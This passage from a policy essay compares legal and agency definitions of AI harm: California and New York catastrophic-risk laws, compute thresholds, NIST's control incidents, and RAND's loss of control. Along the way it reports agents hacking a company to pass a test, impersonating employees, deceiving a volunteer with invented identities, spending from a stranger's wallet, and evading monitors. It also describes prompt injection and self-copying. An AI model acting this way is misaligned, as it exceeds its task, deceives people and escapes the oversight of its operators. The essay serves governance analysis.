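New York has adopted the same definition through a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January to amend the state's RAISE Act. The bill became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

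The definition is less precise than its numbers make it appear, because a developer still has to judge which risks are "foreseeable". If Steinhardt is right that some important failures will not appear in any earlier system, the law may not cover the first case of each, because nobody foresaw it. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, as in Christiano's scenario of institutions that pursue the wrong measures, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident.

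### What murder means for a machine

California's penal code defines murder as an unlawful killing with "malice aforethought". As in English law, the phrase is misleading, because it doesn't require wanting anyone dead. In *People v. Watson* (1981), the state's supreme court held that a drunk driver could face a murder charge, provided he knew that he was endangering life and drove anyway.

SB 53 refers to what the crime would be "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but doesn't specify what that human is supposed to have known or wanted. Requiring the machine itself to have a guilty mind would make the reference to a human pointless, and the clause might never apply. But if no state of mind mattered, the legislature had no reason to write "murder" instead of "killing", and every large enough fatal accident would count.

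The most sensible reading is that a court should imagine a human who did the same things with the same information. If the hospital agent wrote in its plan that the monitors would go dark and shut down the server anyway, a human in its place could well be guilty of murder. If the agent never opened the label, a human would at worst be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. Theft would work similarly. The OpenAI model that spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet had raised the question of permission in its reasoning, so a human who reasoned and acted as it did would probably be a thief. On this reading, a court doesn't have to decide whether a machine has a mind, but it needs a reliable record of what information the machine used, and that record gets worse as models write down less of their reasoning.

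This leaves a large gap. In Shah and colleagues' example, a power-grid agent unwittingly burns out a transmission line. Suppose this causes a blackout in which 60 people die. The death toll is over the threshold, but the risk of such an accident is not a catastrophic risk under either state's law, because the agent has not carried out a cyberattack or murder or evaded anyone's control. California's legislators named malfunctions as well as malicious uses in their findings at the start of SB 53, but their definition leaves out malfunctions like this one.

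The clause on evading control fills part of the gap, because it doesn't refer to any crime. If the grid agent had switched off a safety limit to keep the power flowing, causing 60 deaths, the clause would probably apply even though the agent had no idea that anyone would be hurt. How much the clause adds depends on the meaning of "evading", which neither law defines. The word can describe an act that involves no plan, as when a dog evades control by slipping its lead, or one done knowingly, as when a man evades tax. If courts adopt the second sense, they will again have to ask what the system knew.

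Both states also require developers to report a separate category of event, the "critical safety incident". It includes loss of control of an advanced model that causes any death or bodily injury, though again the laws don't define loss of control. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is injured, unless it occurs in a test designed to bring it out. The deception provision might apply to an agent that switched off its monitors during an ordinary coding job and then denied it.

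### Computation as a measure of danger

These laws apply their main duties only to models above a certain size. Under the EU's Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold, for instance because they have many users. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ and count later training as well as the original run. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

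As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable setting for each piece of text. A model with 500 billion settings trained on 10 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above the European threshold and well below the American one. Nothing known about AI suggests that danger jumps at either threshold.

A threshold like this relies on training computation being a good guide to capability, and capability being a good guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputed the first assumption in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in 2024 when he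 vetoed an earlier bill that covered only the largest and most expensive models, warning that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The drug-design system that generated candidate chemical weapons in 2022 supports his point. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though the law's findings state that smaller developers' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk too.

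The second assumption does not account for how people use a model. Training computation is the same whether an operator runs one copy or 1,200, and whether the copies work for a minute or a week. OpenAI found its agents safer with its customers' instructions and software, but a threshold based on training computation could not reflect that difference because the model was the same.

The best defence of these thresholds is that nothing else is as easy to check in advance. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using computation as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards they need. A first filter doesn't have to measure danger well as long as it misses few dangerous models,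 though the chemical weapons case suggests that this one will miss some. California's Department of Technology has to review the definition every year and recommend changes, considering how easily developers can apply it and outsiders can verify it.

### Limits crossed

On 16 October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) defined a new kind of event in their voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The definition doesn't depend on the model's size, the amount of harm or anyone's state of mind. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, not machines far cleverer than people. As ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

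A *control incident* happens when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", but they must be meant to define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. The incident may happen in development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish it from a cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident, rather than a computer system being the target. One event can be both, but an agent that moves a robot arm without permission or makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident without any hacking.

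They also define a *near-miss*, an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. An example might be an agent that finds an open route to the internet during a test and stops. Near-misses matter because serious accidents are rare. If one such risk in 50 becomes an incident, a laboratory that records only incidents will learn about a weak barrier much later than one that also records near-misses.

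An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so that attack was uninstructed. In the Trajectory Labs experiment, the operators told the agents never to give up, and some agents then impersonated employees. Nobody had told them to do that, so it was presumably uninstructed too, though the instruction never to give up clearly made it more likely.

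The harder case is an agent that an attacker has hijacked, for example by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. NIST, NSA and CISA count the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense because, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues, different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result looks the same. After a hijacking, engineers have to find out how the command got in, whereas after a control incident they have to find out why the agent went beyond its task without being told to.

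The people who respond to an incident often don't know its cause on the first day. If an agent has sent passport scans to a stranger, its operator has to stop it before anybody has searched thousands of web pages for a hidden command. It would be safer to treat every such case as a control incident until somebody finds the command. Messages between agents also make incidents hard to classify. In July, some agents coordinated hundreds of others in an attack. If a message from another agent counted as an adversarial instruction, the largest known control incident would include only the few agents that coordinated the rest. The phrase "one or more agents" suggests that the agencies would judge the group as a whole.

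In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices neglect victims because they are written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. By his count, about half of the cases that laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. His company has an interest in selling them protection, but he is right that it makes little difference to a victim whether an agent was hijacked or acted on its own. The practices do tell laboratories to notify the people affected.

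The practices are voluntary but may still acquire legal force. Lawyers from the firm Epstein Becker Green predict in the National Law Review that the practices will become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Such a benchmark would give courts the sort of objective standard that Ayres and Balkin want.

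*Loss of control* usually means something worse than a control incident. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment and stops has caused a control incident, but few people would say its operator had lost control. An agent that copies itself to servers nobody can find would fit both definitions.

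Somani and colleagues say that governments have no shared definition of loss of control and that companies have no clear threshold for when it should trigger an emergency response. Their own definition doesn't provide a clear threshold either, because almost any failure of a capable system is "potentially" catastrophic and oversight is "adequate" until it fails. The American agencies have a milder form of the same problem with the word "significant", and they leave a scale of severity to future work.

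### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same four cases. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into a company in July to pass a test. In the second, according to Eurasia Review, an agent in AISI's tests that month invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The other two cases are hypothetical. In one, a hidden command in a web page makes an agent send a company's payroll file to a thief. In the other, an agent deletes a live database that it mistakes for a test copy.

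| Definition | Break-in to pass a test | False identities | Hijacked agent | Mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent intended, by Ward and colleagues' definition | The break-in, but not the damage | The deception | Sending the file, but probably not the theft | Clearing a test copy, but not the loss |
| Shah and colleagues' categories | Misalignment | Misalignment | Closest to misuse | Mistake |
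| Critch and Russell's types, if the harm were far larger | Bigger than expected | Bigger than expected | Criminal weaponisation | Worse than expected |
| Ayres and Balkin's objective standards | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU systemic risk | Possible evidence of one | Possible evidence of one | Only if many products share the weakness | Unlikely, since weaker models do the same |
| Catastrophic risk in California and New York | Right kind of conduct, but too little harm | Right kind of conduct, but no harm | Possibly the right kind, but too little harm | Wrong kind of conduct, whatever the loss |
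| Control incident | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it broke a limit on the task |
| Loss of control, as Somani and colleagues define it | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable | Doubtful |

Small changes in the facts could change several of these entries. If the operator had told the agent to delete "the old database", and two databases fitted that description, the deletion was arguably instructed and there was no control incident. If the operator had told it to leave live data alone, there was a control incident, even though the agent never detected that it had broken the rule. If leaving live data alone counted as an implicit policy because any sensible operator wants it, almost every damaging error would be a control incident, and the term would no longer separate agents that exceed their task from agents that do it badly. The agencies could fix this with a few worked examples.

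Only the objective standards cover all four cases, but someone still has to decide what care was reasonable, usually in court and years later. The California and New York laws set thresholds that are easier to apply, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but none of the four events comes near either one. The mistaken deletion would fall outside these laws no matter how much damage it did. That exclusion is a problem if mistakes can be catastrophic, and Perrow's theory of accidents and the prospect of one system running 100 power grids are good reasons to think they can.

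Categories based on what an agent knew are most useful to an engineer choosing between labeling the databases better and monitoring the agent more closely. In an emergency, nobody yet has that information, so these categories are least useful then. "Control incident" is a better category for emergencies because investigators can usually tell from logs and permissions whether an agent crossed a limit long before they can explain why. Hijackings and honest mistakes also need a procedure. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

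Most of these definitions would not cover a chatbot that makes a small share of its distressed users worse, because it crosses no limit, does not evade anyone, and does not cause the harm in a single incident. The EU's definition could cover it, because it counts reach and harm to public health, but only if the harm is specific to the most advanced models. A court could also ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Critch and Russell would move the harm from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference" once the company had measured it and left the chatbot unchanged.
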